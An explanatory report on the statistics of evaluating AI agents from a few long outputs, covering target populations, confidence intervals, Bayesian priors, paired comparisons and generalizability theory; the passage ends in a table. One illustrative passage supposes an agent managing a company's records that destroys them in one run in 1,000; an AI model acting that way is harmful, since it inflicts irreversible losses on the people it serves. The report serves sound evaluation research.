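# Can generalisation be verified from a handful of open-ended outputs?

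## What generalisation means when a system produces a few long outputs

In machine learning, generalisation means that a system's performance on tested cases carries over to untested ones. Nearly every use of a test result relies on it. A firm buying translation software, for example, cares about the test documents only as evidence of how well the software will translate next year's documents. For decades the evidence came mostly from large sets of short items, such as photographs to label or questions with one correct answer. Researchers and companies now also judge AI systems on long pieces of work, such as writing research papers, building a C compiler or running a small office shop. A single piece can take days to produce and days to grade, so an entire evaluation may contain only five, or even one.

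In this report, generalisation means that a system's performance on the judged outputs carries over to the rest of the *target population*, the full set of tasks and conditions about which somebody makes a claim. An *output* is one finished piece of work that a *grader* (a person, program or AI model) judges, and a *task* is the assignment it answers. A *run* is one attempt at a task, and the same system can get different results from different runs at the same task. Most of the systems in question are agents, meaning language models that take actions over many steps. An agent works inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The agent's *log* records everything it did during a run.

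### The textbook case

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a classifier will label photographs. She sets aside several thousand labelled photographs, trains the classifier on others from the same source, and counts its mistakes on the ones she set aside. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe this as estimating one quantity by another. The empirical error is the average over the n test photographs,

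R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the classifier's label for photograph i, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average over the whole distribution from which the photographs come. Three conditions together license the step from the first to the second: the test photographs played no part in building the classifier, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The law of large numbers then pulls R̂ towards R, and theory supplies a margin of error for any given n.

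Even with plenty of test images, the result is specific to one source of photographs. ImageNet, the central image recognition test set of the 2010s, has 1,000 categories and roughly 100 test images for each. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new version by imitating the original collection procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that established models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, which Recht and colleagues attributed to subtle differences in how the new images were gathered. The models' ranking stayed the same.

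Long outputs make every part of this arrangement harder, starting with collecting enough tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that having agents write a C compiler cost about $20,000, and having one publish a simple app in Apple's App Store cost about $1,000. Nobody repeats such exercises hundreds of times. Even large test suites contain few long tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, counted 228 tasks in its January suite, of which only 31 were eight hours or longer. New problems are also scarce. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which testers like because its problems are new, but which supplies only six a year.

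An agent also adds a source of chance that the simple classifier lacks, because two runs at the same task may go quite differently. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore treat each result as two draws, first of a task from the population and then of a run at that task. In their example, two tasks come up with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and an agent succeeds on them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the task probabilities were swapped, the rate would be 0.65 even though the agent was no better at either task, so a success rate depends on both the agent and the population of tasks.

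Nobody has written down that population for research reports. A source of photographs defines its own population, at least roughly, but an evaluator has no list of all research questions from which to draw five at random. Shorter tests often have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test items) for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling from a defined set of tasks for at least some of their items. Another 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets.

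An open-ended report has no correct label yᵢ to compare it with. *QUEST* (2026) describes a way of training agents to write research reports. It grades open-ended reports on instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight, with weights that change from question to question. For an analysis of Apple's strategy, insight gets the largest weight, 0.34. Someone who cared more about comprehensiveness could rank the same reports differently without making a mistake.

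Applying any such standard carefully is slow. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) could cover only two agent-written papers because each needed days of specialists' attention. Automated graders take much less time, but *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, reports that they often miss the finer detail of expert judgement.

### Five accepted reports

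Suppose an agent runs once on each of five tasks and writes a research report for each. One expert reads and accepts all five. The model, scaffold and budget stay the same throughout. A reader might draw any of five conclusions from this result, each with its own target population.

| The agent would succeed ... | Target population | What the five acceptances leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| again on these tasks | all possible runs at the same five tasks | whether each success was a lucky run |
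| on new tasks of the same kind | all tasks of that kind | whether the five were typical |
| with other graders | all qualified graders of these reports | whether this expert was lenient |
| with other scaffolds | the same model under other software and budgets | how much the scaffold contributed |
| in real use | the tasks, users and stakes of actual work | everything the test setting left out |

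Milletarì and Kundu separate the first two, which are easy to confuse because more runs look like more evidence for both. More runs can estimate the agent's success rate on each of the five tasks to any precision. Even if we knew those five rates exactly, we would still be uncertain about tasks nobody has tried, and more runs can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Whether a judgement would hold with other graders is a serious worry in research. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same submissions to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues add that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second round. Results can also depend on the scaffold. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that trivial changes in a benchmark's set-up can flip a result. What such a change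 means depends on the claim being tested. For example, a tight limit on the text a model may process can corrupt a measurement of the model's ability. If the claim is only about this model with this scaffold and this limit, the measurement is sound, but the result may not hold under other limits.

Moving from a benchmark to real use changes several conditions at once. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a benchmark may measure success well yet leave out real credentials and affected users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks each study to state what headlines about successful agents rarely mention: which people, tasks, organisations and AI systems its findings should hold for, and what further evidence would extend them.

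Terminology varies. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "generalisation" for new cases from the same source and "extrapolation" for the step to other benchmarks. A wider sense of "generalisation" that covers both is more convenient for long outputs, because people rarely agree on what the source was, but anyone who uses it must name the target population.

### Can, usually, better

The five reports could also support claims of different strength about the same population. An *existence claim* is that a system can do something at least once under stated conditions, such as "this agent can write a report that an expert in the field accepts." A *rate claim* is about how often the system does it, such as "this agent writes an acceptable report on at least four in five tasks of this kind." A *comparison claim* is about how two systems differ, such as "this agent writes better reports on such tasks than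 that one."

A single good output can establish that an agent is able to do a task, provided that the grader judged it correctly and the log shows that the agent, not a human, did the work. It is much weaker evidence of how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the developer had run the agent on fifty tasks and shown the expert only the best five reports. Those reports could still establish that the agent can succeed, but the expert could not estimate its success rate without knowing about the other forty-five. Kirgis and colleagues see this danger in AI-written papers sent to conferences, since a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

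*Just aware enough* (2026) adopts a definition by Harding and Sharadin, under which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it tries. By this definition, "the agent has the capability to write research reports" is a claim about how often the agent succeeds, and one accepted report is not enough to establish it.

A system can fail for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her. A model can likewise fail because of the format of a prompt. Five rejected reports would therefore be strong evidence against a high success rate but only weak evidence against the existence claim. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the nearest published counterpart to the five-report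 example, experts rejected both of the main papers. The researchers treat this as early evidence that current models *cannot* solve open-ended research questions that take weeks. A few failed runs are better evidence that the models did not solve such questions than that they cannot, although a further run with a different model and scaffold failed in much the same ways.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that in image recognition, rankings of models carry over from one dataset to another but scores do not. A few long outputs, however, usually cannot show which of two agents is better because, as Kapoor and colleagues warn, two runs of one agent can differ by more than the gap between two agents.

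### Whether the test measures what its name promises

A high score may be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test result is evidence about the ability the test is named for. That ability is the "construct", and nobody can measure it directly. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from geography. Many people can't name the capital of Laos, but most of them can pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions provide evidence about knowledge of geography, but of different kinds.

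More data does not close this gap. If the expert in the running example accepts reports mainly because they read smoothly, then the expert's verdicts on five thousand reports would precisely measure how smoothly the system writes but hardly measure its research ability. Bean and colleagues give a real example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers, however many AIME problems the test contained. Conversely, one long task in a realistic setting may closely resemble the work people care about and still be a single observation.

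Psychologists have two standard checks for construct validity, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should track scores on tests of other abilities less closely. Both checks need scores from many systems on several tests. Five reports by one agent don't provide enough data for either check, so the argument for their validity has to rest on the content of the tasks and what the grader attended to.

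### What "verify" can mean

Strictly speaking, to verify a claim is to prove it. A single output can sometimes meet that standard, as when a proof-checking program confirms every step of a mathematical argument. But this doesn't prove that the agent's next argument will be correct. A proof of generalisation would have to cover the whole target population, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assumes that nobody can test a system on every possible input or condition of use.

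In a weaker sense, generalisation means a stated bound on error. One familiar form is the *confidence interval*, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, often 95%. Five successes in five attempts give a wide interval. Dobriban explains another form, which requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Suppose each of the five reports gets a numerical score, and a sixth report is added. If the six are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the chance that the sixth is the worst is exactly one in six, whatever the distribution of scores. However, the six are not exchangeable if a developer picked the first five tasks and a customer brings the sixth.

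No calculation on the scores can establish that assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that independent sampling from one distribution is "not directly testable". They borrow a procedure from educational testing: state the intended conclusion, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to fit. If any one condition fails, it can undermine the inference, so verifying in this third sense means testing the condition that seems weakest. For the five reports, that might mean getting a second expert who does not know the first one's verdict, searching the logs for copied text, or setting new tasks chosen by someone who hopes the agent will fail. A claim that passes such tests deserves some confidence, and more if the tests were hard to pass.

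### Why the problem has grown

Once the strongest systems pass nearly every item on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. Kapoor and colleagues list several popular benchmarks that had successors within two years. Testers respond with longer tasks, which are harder to build and to check. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) partly automates building such tasks because making them by hand costs so much. It expands its suite from 46 tasks to 77 and fixes defects in the original tasks and their checking software that only repeated use revealed.

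Wear also makes the remaining numbers fragile. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowers the figure by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of them asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such a task has no answer key, so this finding, like the acceptance of the five reports, depends on experts reading open-ended work and judging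 whether it is good enough.

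## What probability theory lets a handful of results show

Suppose that the expert who accepts or rejects each report is always right, and that the agent's five tasks are a random sample from the target population. Both assumptions make the evidence look stronger than it is, because real graders make mistakes and evaluators seldom choose tasks at random. They also turn the five acceptances into a textbook problem, whose answer is roughly the strongest conclusion that the count alone can support.

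Let θ (theta) be the agent's success rate across the target population, averaged over both the choice of task and luck within a run. Each attempt then succeeds independently with probability θ, like the toss of a biased coin. By the binomial formula, the chance of k successes in n attempts is C(n, k) θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For five successes in five attempts, this is θ⁵.

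### What five successes rule out

An agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks would get five out of five in about one study in 400. With a success rate of 50%, this would happen in 3% of studies, with 80% in 33%, and with 90% in 59%. The five acceptances are therefore strong evidence against a success rate of 30%, but they barely help distinguish 80% from 90%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, turns this reasoning into a confidence interval. It keeps every value of θ under which the observed result would not be too surprising. For a two-sided 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. For five out of five, that means solving

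θ⁵ = 0.025, so θ = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48.

The upper limit is 1, since an agent that never fails would also produce five successes. A reader who cares only about the lower limit can assign the whole 5% risk of error to it, which raises that limit to 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55.

So five acceptances do not establish the previous section's claim that the agent writes an acceptable report on at least four in five tasks. Establishing it at 95% confidence would take 14 acceptances with no rejections, because 0.8¹⁴ is the first power of 0.8 below 0.05. If one of the five reports were rejected, the two-sided interval would widen to between 0.28 and 0.99.

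A few failures are equally weak evidence of inability. If experts reject all five reports, the interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 0.52. The study by Kirgis and colleagues had two main papers, and two rejections out of two give an interval from 0 to 0.84.

The Clopper-Pearson method produces 95% intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size or true rate. The actual figure is usually higher because the number of successes can only be a whole number, so the intervals are wider than they need to be. With five tasks and a true rate of 0.9, for example, the interval contains 0.9 in about 99% of studies.

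Most published error bars come from a different method. The central limit theorem implies that the average of many independent results varies from study to study in roughly a bell curve. A researcher can therefore estimate the curve's width from the data and report

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n),

where θ̂ is the observed share of successes and the square root is the *standard error*. With five successes in five, θ̂ is 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0/5) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, five accepted reports would prove that the agent never fails. With four out of five, the interval runs from 45% to 115%.

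*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in error bars for real models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-question mathematics competition. If an agent with a true success rate of 90% were tested on five tasks, the result would be the zero-width interval more often than not. The supposed 95% interval would contain the true rate in only about 40% of such studies.

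### How many clean results a low failure rate needs

People who want to rely on an agent often care about its failure rate, f. To rule out a failure rate of f or more at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs n successes in a row, where n is large enough that an agent with failure rate f has at most a 5% chance of producing them. This means (1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). When f is small, the smallest such n is close to 3/f.

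| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Five successes without a failure are just enough to show that the agent fails less than half the time. Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59 successes without a failure. Kapoor and colleagues report that one agent-built C compiler cost $20,000, so 59 would cost about $1.2 million before grading. Even an agent that fails on only 1% of tasks has just a 55% chance of completing all 59, and a single failure raises the number of tasks needed to 93.

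The exchangeability argument that Dobriban explains shows that, after 19 reports with numerical scores, the twentieth has a one in 20 chance of being the worst so far. That chance is an average over all the sets of 19 that the evaluator might have drawn, including lucky ones in which every report was unusually good. Testing 59 outputs instead of 19 limits the risk that a lucky set will mislead the evaluator.

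An evaluator also cannot make up for having only five tasks by running them more times. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from code evaluation about intervals that treat repeated runs as independent results. These intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been for performance on the fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as they should have been for performance on new ones.

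The same paper points out that repeated runs can show that a model is able to solve a problem, but not that it is unable to. After ten failed runs, for example, the success rate per run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The share of problems that a model has solved is therefore a firm lower bound on the share it could ever solve, but the upper bound stays close to 100% as long as some problems remain unsolved.

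### How much depends on the starting point

A prospective user would like to know the probability that this agent will succeed on its next task. Confidence intervals do not give that probability, because they describe how the method used to calculate them performs over many studies. Bayesian statistics does give it, but needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over θ that represents what somebody believed before seeing the results.

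The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors for a success rate θ. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b). After s successes and r failures, it becomes Beta(a + s, b + r), so updating means adding the counts to a and b. The chance of success on the next task is the new mean, (a + s)/(a + b + s + r).

With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every success rate is equally plausible. Five successes turn it into Beta(6, 1), and the chance of a sixth is then 6/7, or about 0.86. A sceptic who has watched many agents fail at research might start from Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.10. After the same five successes, she has Beta(6, 9), and the chance of a sixth is 6/15, or 0.40.

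| Successes so far, with no failures | Chance of another success, uniform prior | Chance of another success, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The sceptic's answer after five results is a weighted average of her starting mean and the observed success rate: (10/15) × 0.10 + (5/15) × 1 = 0.40. Her prior counts for as much as ten results, twice the number she has observed. The gap is even larger for the claim that the agent succeeds on at least four in five tasks, which has a probability of 74% under the uniform prior and 0.04% under the sceptical one.

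One success can also shift two priors with the same mean by very different amounts. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.01, 0.99) both give the first attempt a 1% chance of success. Under Beta(1, 99), the agent's success rate is almost certainly no more than a few per cent, and one success raises the chance of another to only 2%. Under Beta(0.01, 0.99), the agent probably either fails nearly always or succeeds nearly always. One success then raises the chance of another to about 50%, because an agent that nearly always fails would be very unlikely to produce it.

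This helps to explain why a single spectacular result can be persuasive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. The prior probability of success was near zero, so the success is very informative. Wang still applies ordinary statistical standards to small sets of hard agent tasks once the initial surprise is over, because most tests would fail and provide almost no information if success were really that improbable, and tasks that models often solve are no longer that special.

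One reason for an evaluation to accept an answer that depends so heavily on the prior is that the prior can contain real evidence. If earlier versions of an agent failed on 90 of 100 similar tasks, it would be odd to analyse five new results as though nobody had ever tested such an agent. Leaving the prior out does not remove this dependence, because readers bring their own expectations to a confidence interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, chooses a mostly non-Bayesian approach but grants that Bayesian probabilities are closer to what practitioners mistakenly take confidence intervals to mean.

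Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods but warn against informative priors. They argue that the information needed to choose a good one is usually missing or unreliable, and that an arbitrary choice can bias the result. A developer and a critic could each pick a prior that gives the answer they want. Bowyer and colleagues therefore use uniform priors, so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars.

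With five outputs, though, a uniform prior is not neutral. It assigns a 20% probability to a success rate above 80% before anyone has tested the agent, which is generous for a research task that no earlier system could do. With so few outputs, it is better to publish the count along with the answers under several defensible priors. If those answers support the claim under some priors but not others, as they do for "at least four in five", the five outputs have not settled it.

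### Comparing two agents

Suppose a second agent attempts five tasks of its own, also drawn at random, and experts accept two of its reports, compared with five for the first agent. Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two agents were equally good. Under that assumption, every way of distributing the seven acceptances among the ten reports is equally likely. Of the C(10, 7) = 120 ways, ten give the first agent five and the second two, and another ten give the reverse. The p-value is therefore 20/120, or about 0.17.

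At five successes to one, the calculation gives 10/210, or 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. With five outputs each, one agent must therefore lead by at least four successes for the test to detect a difference. The test will usually miss real differences. If the agents' true success rates were 90% and 50%, a study of this size would give p below 0.05 only about 12% of the time. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends making such power calculations in advance, and notes that they may show an evaluation with few questions is not worth running on a particular pair of models.

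A Bayesian analysis of the same five-to-two result favours the first agent much more strongly. With independent uniform priors, the probability that the first agent has the higher success rate is 32/33, or 97%. Bowyer and colleagues explain part of the difference with Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extremely conservative priors. In this example, those priors initially assume that the second agent always succeeds and the first always fails. After updating on the results, the probability that the second agent is better is 1/12, half of Fisher's two-sided p-value.

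The uniform priors, by contrast, probably make the 97% figure too high. They treat the two success rates as unrelated, which implies an average gap of 33 percentage points before any results are seen. Small gaps are more likely than this when the two agents are built on similar models.

Giving both agents the same tasks, or *pairing*, removes one source of luck, because neither agent can win by drawing easier tasks. For each task, the evaluator subtracts one agent's score from the other's and studies the differences. Their variance is

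Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the more the two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, the less the differences vary. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the questions of popular benchmarks. If both agents' scores vary equally, such correlations cut the variance of the difference by 30% to 70%. Five shared tasks would then give about as much precision as 7 to 17 separate tasks for each agent.

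Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of them must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach p = 0.05 in an unpaired comparison, but by only 8 in a paired one. A paired comparison that also averages several answers to each problem needs a difference of 2 to 4 points.

Five pass-or-fail results are too few to get much of this gain. If both agents face the same five tasks and the score is again five to two, they differ on three tasks, and the first agent wins all three. If the agents were equally good, one of them would win all three with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. Even a five-to-nil result gives 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so this exact paired test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with five tasks. Arawjo recommends a less strict version, the McNemar mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result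 and so would give 0.031 for five to nil. However, Arawjo's software produces no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Pairing is still the better design for five tasks, because neither agent can win just by being given easier tasks. It also lets a reader compare how the two agents handled the same problem. But ten passes and failures contain too little information to show the statistical benefit of pairing.

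### What simulations say about small benchmarks

A real agent's true success rate is unknown, so nobody can check directly whether an interval contains it. Bowyer and colleagues therefore simulated evaluations with success rates they set themselves. They drew 100 rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated these 80,000 simulated evaluations with five random seeds, then measured each kind of interval's *coverage*, which is how often it contained the true rate.

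Intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true value less often than they should have at every benchmark size. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals had a coverage of 92.5%, and coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks. For samples as small as the running example's, the binomial formula gives a coverage of about 64% with five results and 50% with three, if the true rates are again uniform. Much of the shortfall comes from samples that are all successes or all failures, because their intervals have zero width and always miss the true rate.

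The bootstrap also failed. This popular method draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed results and measures how much the average varies. When all five results are successes, every new sample contains only successes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too.

For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson score interval. Wilson's method also starts from the bell curve, but it computes the spread from each candidate value of θ instead of from the observed share. The interval is the set of θ for which

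|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

For five successes in five tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 0.57 to 1, and the Bayesian interval runs from 0.54 to just under 1. Both are narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval, which starts at 0.48. However, Wilson's method has a weaker guarantee. With five tasks and a true rate of 0.9, for instance, its interval contains the true rate about 92% of the time, against 99% for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the better choice for someone who needs a lower limit that holds whatever the true rate is.

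The methods differed more in more complicated designs. When questions came in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at all sample sizes. For comparisons of two models, the standard intervals again had coverage well below the target, while Fisher's method gave very wide intervals. With three questions per model, 44% of its intervals for the odds ratio were infinitely wide.

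The main simulations favour the Bayesian methods because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, which automatically gives a Bayesian interval the right average coverage. To address this, they repeated the tests with other distributions. When the true rates clustered around 83% or 17%, the Bayesian intervals became too wide on small benchmarks, and their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the standard method.

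Arawjo's newer simulations measure coverage in the worst scenario as well as on average, using both synthetic data and subsets of real benchmark results. Wilson's interval performed well for a single system, and bootstrap intervals were again overconfident on small samples. For pass-or-fail comparisons on shared tasks, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and it ran much faster. The best alternative is therefore still in dispute, but the same default methods performed poorly in both sets of simulations.

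The case for standard errors rests mostly on larger benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. Anthropic's summary of the paper recommends standard errors for evaluations that often have hundreds or thousands of questions. Standard errors are easy to compute and extend readily to paired comparisons and grouped questions. Wang kept using them after Bowyer and colleagues published their critique, and says the central limit theorem starts to apply at somewhat more than 100 questions.

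Whether 92.5% is close enough to 95% at that size is partly a matter of taste. Bowyer and colleagues agree that standard errors work well with thousands of questions, but they decline to name a minimum. They reply to defenders of standard errors that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks, so there is no reason to guess how many questions are enough. The extra computing time was at most a fifth of a second. None of the defences applies to five outputs, where the standard error can be zero.

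### What no finite sample can measure

If the interval around a success rate is too wide, collecting more results will narrow it. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that collecting more results works for some measures of a model's quality and fails for others.

In this framework, a model is a probability distribution q over texts, and the true distribution is q\*. An evaluator comparing two models knows both exactly but sees q\* only through independent samples, such as documents people have written. A measure is "strongly evaluable" if some finite number of samples is enough to pick the better of any two models, within a chosen margin ε and with at most a chosen risk δ of error. The number may depend on ε and δ, but the same number must work for all models and all true distributions.

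A single test g assigns each text a number between fixed limits, such as 1 if a program compiles and 0 if it does not. The measure is the gap between the model's average and the true average, |E_q\*[g(x)] − E_q[g(x)]|. Aiyer and colleagues show that if g never exceeds B in absolute value, a sample of the order of B² log(1/δ)/ε² texts is enough to estimate the gap, because no single text can move the average by much.

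The number of samples needed can still be large. For a pass-or-fail test, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for bounded quantities, shows that n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples are enough to estimate the pass rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. By this formula, estimating a pass rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 185 samples. Five samples give a margin of 61 percentage points either way at the same confidence.

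An evaluator may also want to know the largest gap that *any* test in a class can find. What samples can show then depends on how flexible the class is, which is measured by its *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of texts that the class's pass-or-fail tests can sort into passes and failures in every possible way. A short checklist of tests fixed in advance, for example, has a small VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, the measure is strongly evaluable, although richer classes need more samples. If it is infinite, the best possible guarantee is much looser, allowing the chosen model's gap to be up to three times the other's, plus ε.

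The negative results concern measures that compare the probabilities of individual texts. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over true texts of log(q\*(x)/q(x)). It has no upper limit, because the log ratio grows without bound as the model's probability for a text that occurs approaches zero.

The proof uses two models that differ only in the probabilities they give to two rare texts. Both give nearly all their probability to one common text. The first model gives one rare text a probability of η (eta) and the other a far smaller probability, ηe⁻ᴹ, and the second model swaps them. Suppose η is one in 1,000 and M is 10,000. If the first model is true, the second has a KL divergence of about 10 from it, and raising M increases the divergence without limit. Yet five samples have a 99.5% chance of containing neither rare text, in which case they cannot be used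 to tell which model is true. Taking more samples does not help in general, because for any sample size, η can be small enough that the samples will probably contain neither rare text.

Aiyer and colleagues prove the same for the wider family of Rényi divergences, and for any single test whose values have no limit. Limiting the penalty for each text doesn't always solve the problem. They examine a measure that does this by only counting how often the model gives a text less than some fixed fraction of its true probability. This measure isn't evaluable either, because two nearly identical true distributions can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. It becomes evaluable if every text that can occur has some minimum probability and none lies close to the cut-off.

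These theorems do not show that long outputs are impossible to evaluate. They assume independent samples from the true distribution and a test that always gives the right value. The impossibility results show only that no method works in every case, so a method may still work for models that resemble the truth closely enough. Most importantly, the samples in the theorems are examples of what the model should produce, whereas five agent-written research reports are examples of what the agent does produce, and nobody has a true distribution of research reports to compare them with.

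The bounded case carries over to an agent's outputs, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent draws from any bounded distribution. The difficulty with rare events carries over too. Suppose an agent that manages a company's records destroys them in one run out of 1,000, at a cost of $10 million. Its average loss is $10,000 a run, but an evaluator who watches five runs has a 99.5% chance of seeing no loss at all. If there is no limit on what a failure could cost, no number of runs without a failure can bound the average loss. The evaluator can still bound how often such failures occur, but would need 2,995 runs without one to show at 95% confidence that they happen in fewer than one run in 1,000.

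## Studies of how scores vary by task, run and grader

The binomial calculations for the five reports combined chance variation from the choice of task with chance variation within each run, and took the expert's verdicts as correct. An evaluator with a limited budget has to separate the effects of task, run and grader, because whether to pay for new tasks, repeated runs or a second grader depends on which makes scores vary most. Generalizability theory is a method for working this out. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard textbook. Psychologists developed it for examinations, where a student may do well on one essay question and badly on the next.

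### Splitting the variance

The evaluator first chooses what to compare using the scores and the conditions under which the result should hold. Here, the evaluator is comparing AI systems, and the result should hold for new tasks and new runs.

The next step is a study that estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, called that source's *variance component*. Ideally, every system attempts every task several times. The spread among one system's runs at the same task gives the run-to-run variance, σ²ᵣ. The system-by-task variance, σ²ₛₜ, is how much systems do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, after allowing for how good the system is and how hard the task is. The system variance, σ²ₛ, is how much the systems would still differ if their scores were averaged over endless tasks and runs. If each system runs only once per task, the evaluator can estimate the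 sum of σ²ₛₜ and σ²ᵣ but can't separate them.

With these components, the evaluator can predict how reliable any planned design would be. For n tasks with m runs at each,

relative error variance = σ²ₛₜ/n + σ²ᵣ/(nm),

generalizability coefficient = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + relative error variance).

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the expected correlation between the systems' scores in two studies of the same design that each draw a new sample of tasks.

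The error is "relative" because it includes only variation that can change how systems compare with each other. When all systems attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers every score but does not change the gaps between them. Relative error is therefore appropriate for a claim that compares systems. A claim about a rate, such as "at least four in five", also depends on whether the evaluator happened to draw easy tasks, so its error must also include the variance in task difficulty divided by n. Brennan calls the coefficient calculated with this error the dependability coefficient, and it is never higher than the generalizability coefficient.

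### New tasks or more runs

The example in the table has a system variance of 1, a system-by-task variance of 3 and a run-to-run variance of 2. The last column gives the chance that the better of two randomly chosen systems gets the higher score, assuming that scores follow bell curves.

| Design | Outputs per system | Relative error variance | Coefficient | Chance of ranking two systems correctly |
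|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 1 run each | 5 | 3/5 + 2/5 = 1.00 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 5 tasks, 4 runs each | 20 | 3/5 + 2/20 = 0.70 | 0.59 | 78% |
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 | 3/20 + 2/20 = 0.25 | 0.80 | 85% |

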